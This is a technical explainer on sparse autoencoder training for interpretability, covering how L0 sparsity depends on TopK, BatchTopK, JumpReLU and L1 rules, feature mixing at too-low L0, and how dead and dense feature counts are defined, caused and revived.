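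## Why L0 means different things under different sparsity rules

Rescaling the weights distorts L1 and average activations but doesn't affect L0. Changing the sparsity rule, however, can make L0 simply match a value the researcher chose, so that it no longer measures a result of training.

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on the same image embeddings, each with a target L0 of about 380, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

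| Rule | What determines L0 | Mean L0 | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k, on every input | 380.0 | 0.0 |
| BatchTopK | k, on average over a training batch | 381.1 | 0.07 |
| JumpReLU | learned thresholds | 383.3 | 3.2 |
| L1 | a penalty coefficient, tuned by trial | 345.9 | 1.0 |

The TopK runs have exactly the same L0 because training cannot change it. The L1 runs missed the target L0 by 9% because the team could only adjust a coefficient and then measure the resulting L0.

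### L1: an outcome that can move on its own

Under an L1 penalty, the same coefficient $\lambda$ can produce very different L0 values, even on normalised data. In Anthropic's April 2024 results for one layer of a model, $\lambda=2$ gave an L0 of 264 on the MLP neurons and 82 on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to). At $\lambda=10$, the two values were 26 and 9. Researchers therefore have to measure L0 for every run and every site.

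L0 is also unstable. The same update warns against carelessly comparing runs by L0 and error, and cites the case mentioned earlier, in which L0 fell by 30% while the error and the L1 sum barely moved. Weak features would produce figures like these, although Anthropic does not say whether they were the cause. Suppose an input activates 50 features at a strength of 1 and another 20 at a strength of 0.02, all with perpendicular decoder vectors of length one. L0 is 70 and the L1 sum is 50.4. If a longer run switches off the 20 weak features, L0 falls by 29%, the L1 sum falls by 0.8%, and the squared error grows by 0.008, compared with a total squared length of about 50. A researcher who watched only L0 would conclude that the SAE from the longer run was much sparser, although it describes the data in almost the same way. Counting only features whose scaled activations exceed a small cutoff would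 reduce the swing in L0.

### TopK: a check on the code

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that with TopK, "k directly is the $L_0$". A TopK encoder with random weights normally has the same L0 as a trained one, so a flat L0 curve is not evidence that training has settled.

L0 can still fall below $k$ in that paper's code, which selects the $k$ largest pre-activations and then applies ReLU to them. If $k$ is 64 and an input gives only 40 features a positive pre-activation, the other 24 selected values are negative, ReLU turns them into zeros, and L0 is 40. A measured L0 below $k$ is worth investigating, because it means that fewer than $k$ features had positive pre-activations. Example code published by Stevens selects the $k$ largest pre-activations without applying a ReLU. Unless another part of the program applies one, the 24 negative values remain, and `f !=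 0` counts 64 active features where `f > 0` counts 40.

Under BatchTopK, the average L0 across a batch should always equal $k$, which makes it a good value to check in an automated test. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies BatchTopK SAEs to a model that generates molecules, includes unit tests asserting that this average equals $k$, in this case 64. Passing the test confirms that the selection step works but provides no information about the molecules or the features.

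### BatchTopK: one value in training, another in use

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per input, so the variation between inputs carries information that the average does not. In GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found a cluster of inputs with very few active features and traced it to the token that marks the beginning of a text. That token has little content, but a TopK SAE would activate as many features on it as on any other token. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), however, BatchTopK in effect assumes that the number of active features on each input is drawn independently, unaffected by neighbouring words.

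Under the batch rule, whether a feature fires on an input also depends on the other inputs in the batch. A feature may fire on a word in one batch and stay off in another because the second batch contains stronger activations elsewhere. The fixed threshold used after training removes this dependence, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it lets L0 vary with the data.

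In the four-feature example from the first section, input A had pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, and input B had 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.0. With a threshold of 0.35, A activates three features and B activates one. On an equal mix of the two, L0 is 2, the same as $k$. On data with four inputs like A for every one like B, L0 rises to 2.6. If the evaluation script leaves the SAE in training mode, the batch rule still applies and the script reports 2 on both datasets. L0 therefore needs to be measured on each dataset with the threshold applied.

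The threshold can also be missing. Stevens's BatchTopK code stores it in a separate buffer that starts at zero. If the buffer is still zero at inference, the code falls back to a plain ReLU, so every positive pre-activation is active. In the example, L0 would be 3, and in an SAE with tens of thousands of features it could be far above $k$.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) replaces the batch rule with one threshold per feature instead of a single threshold for all features. It calibrates these thresholds on 5 million tokens so that each feature fires about as often as it did under the batch rule, which preserves individual firing rates as well as their total. The average firing rate over all features equals L0 divided by the number of features, so two BatchTopK SAEs with the same $k$ and width must have the same average, and their firing rates can differ only in how they are spread across features.

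Two SAEs with the same $k$ are not necessarily interchangeable. The Alignment Forum post *BatchTopK* reports that applying the batch rule to a TopK-trained SAE worked poorly, as did applying the per-input rule to a BatchTopK-trained one. The post notes that its results come from a single sweep of settings. Users can also change L0 after training. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that BatchTopK reconstructions kept improving as L0 at inference rose from 128 to 512, although the largest $k$ in training was 128. The $k$ in an SAE's file name may therefore differ from the L0 used for its published scores.

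### JumpReLU: L0 depends on how thresholds learn

Under JumpReLU, the researcher again picks a coefficient, and the L0 results from training. To get L0 values near 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

L0 also depends on the width of the straight-through window, because only pre-activations within half that width of a threshold can move it. SAELens's example for Google's original method sets both the initial threshold and the window width to 0.01, so at first only pre-activations between 0.005 and 0.015 affect the threshold. Its example for Anthropic's method uses an initial threshold of 0.1 and a window width of 2, so the initial range is −0.9 to 1.1.

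When L0 does not fall, the cause can depend on the sparsity rule. With an L1 penalty, the obvious remedy is a larger coefficient. For Google's method, SAELens recommends training on at least 2 billion tokens and, if L0 has still not dropped by the end, widening the window and possibly raising the initial threshold. The penalty may be strong enough but have little effect because too few pre-activations fall inside the window. Anthropic's version gives the penalty more ways to lower L0, because the straight-through gradient goes to all the SAE's weights and the smooth penalty also pushes directly on weak activations.

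Thresholds do not reliably indicate L0. On Gemma 2 2B, *Sparse but Wrong* finds that BatchTopK thresholds fall as L0 rises, as expected, but average JumpReLU thresholds rise with L0. Encoder biases also rise, which may offset the higher thresholds.

Researchers can make L0 a target under either penalty. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses a controller to adjust the L1 or JumpReLU coefficient during training until L0 reaches a chosen value. The L0 curve from such a run looks like any other, so readers need to know whether a controller was used.

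### The penalty schedule

Most recipes introduce the penalty gradually, because a strong penalty at the start can kill features. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, the penalty coefficient rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training, which is 10,000 of the suggested 200,000 steps. By the halfway point, the SAE has trained under the final penalty for 90,000 steps, so its L0 is a reasonable forecast of the final L0.

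In the Anthropic recipe of January 2025, the sparsity penalty coefficient rises throughout the run, reaching half its final value at the midpoint. The recipe also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features fire on each input at the start, to avoid dead features. In an SAE with 131,072 features, each feature initially fires on about 7.6% of inputs. To reach a final L0 of 100, training has to remove 99% of that activity. A mid-run L0 of 1,000 would suggest a failed run under the 2024 schedule but could be on course under the 2025 one, because the penalty is still rising. The final L0 is also harder to predict because the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, so the last fifth of the penalty increase acts through smaller and smaller weight updates.

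Runs described by the same method name can use different sparsity schedules. SAELens offers both Anthropic's and Google's penalties, and its example for the Anthropic version raises the coefficient over the full run. *Sparse but Wrong* follows the same Anthropic recipe but raises the coefficient only over the first 100 million tokens and omits the learning-rate decay. The stated reason is to keep the penalty constant for most of training. In a billion-token run, the increase ends 10% of the way through. Two teams could therefore both describe their SAEs as "Anthropic-style JumpReLU" but have L0 curves that aren't comparable before the last step.

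### Plots of sparsity against reconstruction

To compare SAE designs, researchers train each one at several sparsity levels and plot each SAE's L0 against its reconstruction score. They prefer the design that reconstructs better at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued for JumpReLU this way, claiming the best fidelity "at a given sparsity level".

The comparison needs SAEs with matching L0, which is hard to arrange when L0 is an outcome of training. Bussmann and colleagues object that the JumpReLU evaluation took the nearest available SAE from each sweep and so compared SAEs with significantly different L0. In the runs by Stępień and colleagues, the L1 SAE explains 89.9% of the variance and the TopK SAE 97.0%, but the L1 SAE also has 9% fewer active features, so the gap is not entirely due to the design. Anthropic's 30% case is a bigger problem for these plots, because L0 can change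 a lot while the error barely changes.

Even at the same L0, an active feature may not contribute equally in two designs. On Pythia 70M, a small language model, Chaudhry and colleagues measured shrinkage of up to about 25% under an L1 penalty at an L0 near 22. If every contribution is 25% too small, the squared error is $0.25^2$, or about 6% of the squared signal, even when exactly the right features are active. On the plot, this looks like a worse decomposition. Designs can also differ in how evenly activation is spread across features. At an L0 of about 128, the busiest 10% of features carried 86% of the total activation in the team's TopK SAE. That SAE scored 0.90 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfectly even use and values near 1 mean extreme concentration. The team's own design, which penalises highly active features more, scored 0.67.

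Comparing SAEs by their error at equal L0 also assumes that lower error means better features. Stępień and colleagues also tested how well each SAE's active features identify the object in an image. The L1 SAE had the highest accuracy, 76%, despite its poor reconstruction, followed by JumpReLU at 68% and TopK at 61%. BatchTopK explained 97.3% of the variance but scored only 0.2%, close to chance with 1,000 classes. A gap this large may reflect the scoring method as much as the features. Synthetic data allows a more direct test of whether lower error means better features.

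### *Sparse but Wrong*: the toy models

The main toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, has 50 orthogonal true features in a 100-dimensional space. An average input activates 11 of them, with random correlations between which features fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data with $k$ set to 5, 11 and 18. With $k = 11$, the SAE recovered the true features. With $k = 18$, it learned many of them correctly but mixed others together. With $k = 5$, every SAE feature was a mixture, and the features that fired most often were the worst affected.

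A smaller model isolates the cause. It has five true features, with two active at a time on average, and one of them tends to fire with the other four. The experimenters started an SAE at the exact correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, slightly below the correct value of 2. The SAE features for the other four each picked up part of that one feature's direction. When that feature instead tended to be absent while the others fired, the four SAE features picked up a negative component of its direction. Without correlation, no mixing appeared. The paper suggests that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

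A two-feature example from the paper's proof shows that mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose true feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs and together with true feature 2 on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest. Both features always fire at strength 1. Inputs have 1.2 active features on average, but the SAE is allowed to use only one.

| Direction of the SAE feature | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both active | Average error |
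|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixed: (0.83, 0.55) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed direction is wrong on every input where anything fires, yet its average error is less than half as large. The same happens in the 50-feature model. With L0 limited to 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that the experimenters built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88. On a plot of sparsity against reconstruction, the hand-built SAE has the higher error at every L0 below 11, so a training method that found perfect features would look worse than one that didn't.

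The paper also proves that when some inputs have more active true features than $k$ allows, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. The proof covers SAEs without biases whose encoder and decoder share weights. Under those assumptions, a small positive mixture lowers the error however the features are correlated. The proof therefore does not explain the negative mixtures in the experiments, or why uncorrelated features stayed separate. The trained SAEs had biases and separate encoder weights, which may account for the difference.

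The order in which an SAE passes through L0 values also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two further SAEs that both finished at the correct L0 of 11. The SAE that started at 20 and came down learned the true features, but many features of the one that started at 2 and went up were still wrong at the end. We therefore can't tell from the final L0 which path a run took. Both of Anthropic's schedules begin with little or no penalty and grow sparser, which is the safer direction in this experiment.

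### Finding a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the paper proposes an indirect sign. If many SAE features absorb the same unwanted component, their decoder vectors become more alike. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $m$ decoder vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\big|$$

If otherwise perpendicular decoder vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with one shared direction, every pair has a cosine of 0.09 instead of zero. Cosines ignore length, so decoder norms don't affect $c_{\text{dec}}$. A researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the L0 where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is lowest. In the toy model, this was 11.

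Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a known property of a text using only a few SAE features. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and scores on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near the same L0. This agreement between two quite different measures is the strongest part of the evidence from language models.

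The method identifies a range of suitable L0 values more reliably than a single value. For one Gemma layer, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, and the paper recommends $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Adjusting L0 automatically during training worked in toy models but needed extensive tuning on language models.

The suitable L0 also depends on the sparsity rule. At another Gemma layer, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, and JumpReLU kept much better probing scores at high L0. BatchTopK features all share one threshold, and at an L0 of 750 some appeared to fire too often while others still fired too rarely. L0 can't show both problems because it is a single average.

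### Do most SAEs have too low an L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of open-source SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, and found that most were below 100. But they estimate that a suitable L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250.

The paper's conclusion is well supported for SAEs like those in its experiments. A BatchTopK SAE with about 33,000 features and an L0 of 50 on that layer is well below the probing peak. The survey doesn't provide enough evidence to extend the conclusion to most published SAEs, because it pools different models, layers and widths, and the right L0 varies with all of them. In the paper's toy model, which has 50 true features, narrowing the SAE to 25 features lowered the best L0 from 11 to about 7.6. The language-model results also come from a few layers of two small models. Probing measures how useful the features are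 for concepts that researchers chose in advance, which is only indirect evidence that the features are the true ones.

Later work qualifies the idea that L0 has one correct value. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) reports that L0 governs a trade-off between precision, the share of a feature's firings that are correct, and recall, the share of a concept's occurrences that the feature catches. The preferred L0 can then depend on which kind of mistake matters more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about excessive sparsity because of a different problem. In its image SAEs, a specific feature such as "tennis racket" tends to suppress the general feature "tennis" that should accompany it. The paper suggests that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations could be more useful, but does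 not test this.

Researchers still choose very different L0 targets. In 2025, *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* described the range from 128 to 512 as rarely used. In 2026, Stępień and colleagues aimed for 380, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* used a BatchTopK baseline with a target of 400, while *MetaSAEs* used 64. SAELens sets $k$ to 100 by default, whether the SAE has 4,096 features or a million, although the toy results suggest that the wider SAE needs a higher L0.

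## Dead features: what the count measures

L0 is an average, so it can stay the same while thousands of features stop firing. A TopK SAE with 65,536 features and $k=100$ has an L0 of 100 whether all its features fire on some inputs or 60,000 of them never fire. Researchers count dead features to measure how much of the SAE is in use. The result depends on how long they wait before calling a feature dead, and on whether the training method lowers the count.

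### How long a feature must stay silent

Suppose a feature fires at random on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that it stays silent over $W$ inputs is

$$(1-p)^W \approx e^{-pW}$$

A feature that fires once in 2 million inputs can therefore be alive under one rule and dead under another.

| Rule for calling a feature dead | Chance that this feature counts as dead |
|---|---|
| Silent for the last 10 million inputs | 0.7% |
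| Firing rate below one in a million | 100%, given enough data to measure the rate |
| Never fires on 100,000 evaluation inputs | 95% |

The window of 10 million inputs that Anthropic used in 2024 is still in use. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts a feature as dead if TopK selected it on none of the last 10 million activations. It counts no feature as dead until training has covered that many, so the count is zero at the start of every run, however many features are inactive.

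Other papers use a fixed dataset instead of a moving window. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to the embeddings behind a medical search system, counts a feature as dead if it fires on neither the training documents nor the training queries. A feature for a subject missing from those texts would count as dead even if it worked on other texts.

Some studies use two rules for counting dead features. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) count a feature as dead during training if it doesn't fire in a window of 256,000 examples, and after training if it doesn't fire on 100,000 held-out examples. A feature that fires on average once in 200,000 inputs has a 28% chance of counting as dead under the first rule and a 61% chance under the second. They chose 100,000 because death rates levelled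 off at about that sample size in the models they tested, which means few of their features can have fired at rates close to this one. That may not hold for a much larger SAE with many rare features.

A threshold can also be too vague to reproduce. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, count features that never fire or fire less often than "a small threshold", but don't give its value. Their method uses SAE features to find rare visual concepts in image collections, so the threshold could determine whether a rare concept is counted as a concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a value, $10^{-4}$, but describes it both as a cutoff on firing frequency and as an "activation threshold". A feature that fires strongly on one input in 20,000 would be dead if the cutoff applies to frequency but alive if it applies to strength.

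### A window stored in training steps

At a batch size of 4,096, ten million inputs take about 2,441 training steps. Suppose the code stores the window for counting dead features as 2,441 steps, and someone later raises the batch size to 32,768. The window now covers about 80 million inputs. A feature that fires on average once in 20 million inputs has a 61% chance of not firing during the window before the change and a 2% chance after it. In an SAE with 1,000 such features, the dead count would drop from about 610 to about 20, although the features fire as often as before.

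Batch sizes have changed by this much in practice. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread used batches of 2,048 or 4,096, and its January 2025 recipe used 32,768. The training loop in the first section avoids the problem by increasing its counter by the number of inputs in each batch, `len(x)`, instead of by one per step.

The formula assumes that firings are spread evenly through the data. In real text they tend to cluster, because a document about chess activates a chess feature many times and the next thousand may not activate it at all. Unless the code shuffles its inputs well, such a feature will go longer without firing than its average rate suggests.

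### Features that fire too rarely to matter

A 2023 replication of Anthropic's first SAE results, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found no dead features. But about 60% of its 16,384 features fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, forming a separate cluster with much lower firing frequencies than the rest. In a comparable SAE, Bricken and colleagues had found that 4% of features were dead and 7% were in the ultra-rare cluster.

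Removing the ultra-rare features lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, and they did not appear interpretable. Their encoder vectors were also nearly identical, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. More than half of the SAE was redundant, even though the dead-feature count was correctly zero by its definition.

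Every 120 million tokens, the repair code reset all features that fired on fewer than one input in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster of ultra-rare features began to fire slightly more often and drifted above that cutoff, so the code stopped resetting them.

The cause is not settled. A commenter on the replication suggested that these features were dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so the process slows as the feature fires less often and may not finish before training ends. The late upward drift fits this idea poorly. In its February 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team took the related view that the L1 penalty kills features before they find a useful direction.

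Conversely, features labelled as dead can still fire. In their synthetic-data benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more dead features in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with a revival loss switched on. These features fired occasionally, but much less often than the window required. They take this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution, which is a different problem from features receiving no training signal. Plotting all the firing rates would show both this case and the 2023 cluster, whereas a single count can miss either.

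### Dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same design and settings on many models. Almost no features were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the activations. In some models, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Before any training, these dimensions can already determine which features fire.

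Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation of feature $i$ is

$$\pi_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The left-hand term is a constant shift, and the other is a signal that depends on the input. If one dimension always has a value near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a weight of −0.01 on that dimension contributes about −10 on every input. The signal is too small to offset this, so the feature never fires. With a weight of +0.01, the feature fires on every input.

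A feature is *dead by ReLU* if its pre-activation is never positive. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also be *dead by TopK*, meaning that its pre-activation is never among the $k$ largest, even if it is often positive.

How many features die depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The derivation uses the fact that encoder vectors start out as random directions of length one. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of different features then follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$. Each feature's signal varies over inputs with standard deviation of about $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature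 is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that even this largest signal leaves it below zero. The share of features with such a shift is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out. For TopK, the bar is higher than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the features with the largest shifts win on nearly every input, so a feature has to reach roughly the shift of the $k$-th highest of the $n$ features. That bar lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, which gives

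$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For $\gamma=5$, $k=64$, $n=8{,}192$ and $N=100{,}000$, $C=4.26$ and $t_k=2.42$. The formulas give a dead fraction of $\Phi(-0.85)$, or about 20%, under ReLU and $\Phi(1.57)$, or about 94%, under TopK, with the same activations and encoder. The 94% includes the 20% of features that are never positive. The other 74% are positive on some inputs but never among the top 64. A researcher who switched this SAE from ReLU to TopK would see the initial dead count rise almost fivefold, and might mistake the increase for a bug.

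The evaluation sample also enters the formula, through $C$, but it matters less.

| Evaluation inputs, $N$ | $C$ | Dead under ReLU, $\gamma=5$ | Dead under TopK, $\gamma=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 27% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 23% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 4.26 | 20% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 17% | 93% |

### How well $\gamma$ predicts death

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with initial death rates in 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, so $\gamma$ puts the layers in roughly the right order. Rank correlation doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted percentages, but some of those are close too. For AlphaFold3, which has a $\gamma$ of about 15, the TopK formula predicts the measured rate of 98%.

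The formula predicts too many dead features when activations have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some features it predicted would be dead fired on a few extreme inputs. The formula's TopK version is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

If some inputs have much longer activation vectors than others, they inflate $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ and make $\gamma$ look small, although a vector's length has no effect on which features rank highest. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation between unadjusted $\gamma$ and feature death was −0.61, so layers with more dead features tended to look safer. The team therefore rescales each activation vector to a standard length before measuring $\gamma$, but trains the SAEs on the original activations.

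In the equation, the shift disappears if the decoder bias, which the encoder subtracts from every input, starts at the centre of the data instead of at zero. This is mean-centring, although the team prefers the geometric median, a robust alternative to the mean. Centring cut the initial death rate from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any revival method. The surviving features were also better. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73.

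Centring failed on Evo1, a genome model, where 73% of features were still dead at the start and about 58% after training. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components, the directions in which the data varies most, account for 99% of the variance, so TopK can select only features aligned with those four. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of dead features to zero.

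Recipes have differed on this step, often without comment. Bricken and colleagues started the bias at the centre of the data, but Anthropic's later recipes start it at zero. The January 2025 recipe partly offsets the shift, indirectly, by choosing each encoder bias so that the feature fires at a set rate. Someone who copied the zero bias but not the encoder biases could get many more dead features on a model with a high $\gamma$, but almost no difference on GPT-2.

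### A steady count can hide turnover

Training can revive both kinds of dead features, but it does so through different parameters. Features that are dead by TopK return when the dominant features become less active, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top k. In synthetic data with $\gamma=20$, this took about 200,000 steps. Features that are dead by ReLU return only as the decoder bias gradually learns the mean, and they never returned when the experimenters froze that bias. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the bias had moved less than 0.3% of the way to the mean after 100,000 steps.

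While the bar drops, it also pushes some active features below zero. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points, and the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. The usual dead-feature count would barely change, because the total fell by only 3 points, even though most of the SAE had moved from a kind of dead feature that training fixes quickly to one that it fixes very slowly. Logging the two kinds separately takes little work, because the code only needs to record whether each feature's pre-activation was ever positive.

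### When revival methods make the count a target

Most recipes try to revive dead features. Researchers can resample them, use ghost grads, which add a training signal from a separate reconstruction made by the dead features, or use AuxK, an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Anthropic's pre-activation loss puts a small penalty on features that fail to fire, and it doesn't require defining when a feature is dead. Read literally, its published formula lowers the feature's threshold, while the name suggests that it also raises the pre-activation. Either change makes the feature more likely to fire.

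With AuxK, the definition of a dead feature becomes part of the training method. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the auxiliary loss has a weight of 1/32 and applies to the 256 dead features with the highest encoder scores. At most 3 of the 16,384 features in a run were dead at the recorded checkpoints. If the window grew from 10 million to 80 million inputs, as in the batch-size example, AuxK would take eight times as long to act on a silent feature, so the change would affect the SAE as well as the chart.

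AuxK also gives no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is always negative, because it uses only the positive part of each dead feature's pre-activation. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that AuxK lowered the final death rate from about 75% to 25%, where it plateaued. Their experiments suggest that it mainly keeps features that are dead by TopK (sometimes positive, but never in the top k) from becoming dead by ReLU (never positive).

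Once a loss such as AuxK pushes down the number of dead features, a low count is weak evidence about the rest of the method. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests an encoder that scores features by cosine similarity instead of the usual dot product. With AuxK on, both encoders had about 0% dead features and nearly equal reconstruction scores. Turning AuxK off revealed a large difference. On three layers of Qwen3-8B, the standard encoder left 61%, 83% and 78% of features dead, compared with 41%, 72% and 28% for the version of the cosine encoder that learns a separate scale for each feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% dead and the cosine encoder at most 0.1%. These runs used only 50 million tokens, and longer runs might narrow the gap.

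The same paper shows that equal counts do not mean equally useful features. In the runs with AuxK, at least 99% of features were alive under both encoders, but the cosine encoder did 14.6% better on sparse probing.

Dead-feature counts are hard to compare when only some of the designs use revival methods. Zhang and colleagues report 2,773 and 6,331 dead features for two ReLU SAEs, 472 and 529 for TopK, and 191 and 230 for BatchTopK, out of 16,384 features per SAE. The TopK and BatchTopK runs used AuxK, a revival method, and the ReLU runs did not, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the sparsity rule. The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK is fairer because both used AuxK. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* likewise cites a 65% death rate for an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features and 7% for an OpenAI SAE with 16 million, and attributes the lower figure to a combination of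 revival techniques.

The count can also vary widely between runs by chance. In *Explanations that Transfer*, AuxK lowered the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, but the 95% confidence interval around 38 was ±116. The interval includes impossible negative counts, which suggests that the three runs differed widely.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that revival methods don't fix the geometric cause of dead features. In their account, when true features point in similar directions, the best sparse description of an input becomes unstable, and a simple encoder can't learn it. They trained every design without revival methods. On synthetic data whose feature directions were very similar, TopK lost more than 95% of its features and their own design lost about 41%. The TopK result is evidence only about TopK without AuxK, the revival method most people train it with.

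A large mean may also have contributed to their result. They made the directions similar by adding one shared direction to all of them. If the 16 active features on each input have positive and roughly equal strengths, the shared parts add up to a nearly constant offset, and $\gamma$ is about 12. The TopK formula then predicts that about 96% of the 1,024 features are dead at the start. Repeating the experiment with mean-centering would show how much the similarity itself matters.

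### What a low count leaves out

An SAE can have no dead features and still waste most of its capacity on duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse description of each input. In one stripped-down version, trained on the image model CLIP, no features were dead, but 9,270 of 12,288 were near-duplicates of others, leaving only 25% distinct. Adding a correction for shrinkage and a penalty on similar features that fire together reduced the duplicates to one.

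The dead count can fall while the SAE also loses useful features. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues standardised each input's activations, a common preprocessing step. This reduced the death rate from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without it. A high count is still a warning, since a feature that never fires can't represent anything. When the count is low, researchers need other evidence, such as concept coverage, probing scores or the number of duplicates, to tell whether the features that do fire are useful.

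### Features that are almost always on

The dead-feature count covers only one end of the range of firing rates. Dense features, often defined as those that fire on more than 10% of inputs, are at the other end. They are hard to interpret from examples because they fire on so many kinds of text, and researchers have suspected that they are another by-product of training. The mean offset lends some support to that suspicion, because at the start of training it silences half the features and keeps many others on all the time.

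In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training alone creates dense features. They took an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions that the SAE's dense features covered from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce their number.

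The experiment shows that dense features come from something in the activations, but a meaningless constant offset would give the same result. Better evidence of meaning comes from what particular features do. Some track how far a word is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, near the end of the model, make next words that begin with a certain letter more likely. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about its next word, and removing that pair from the activations makes the model's predictions more confident. It makes sense that the position and uncertainty features are dense, because a model needs that information on almost every word. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they expect some of the rest to be noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

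Dense features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions and cover the two halves of one line. According to the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the space that dense features span is stable across random seeds, but the individual features are not. An SAE may therefore find a real dense structure but divide it into features arbitrarily.

This matters for methods that penalise high firing rates. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense features might be the basis of a real multi-dimensional structure. If so, splitting them into rarer features could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

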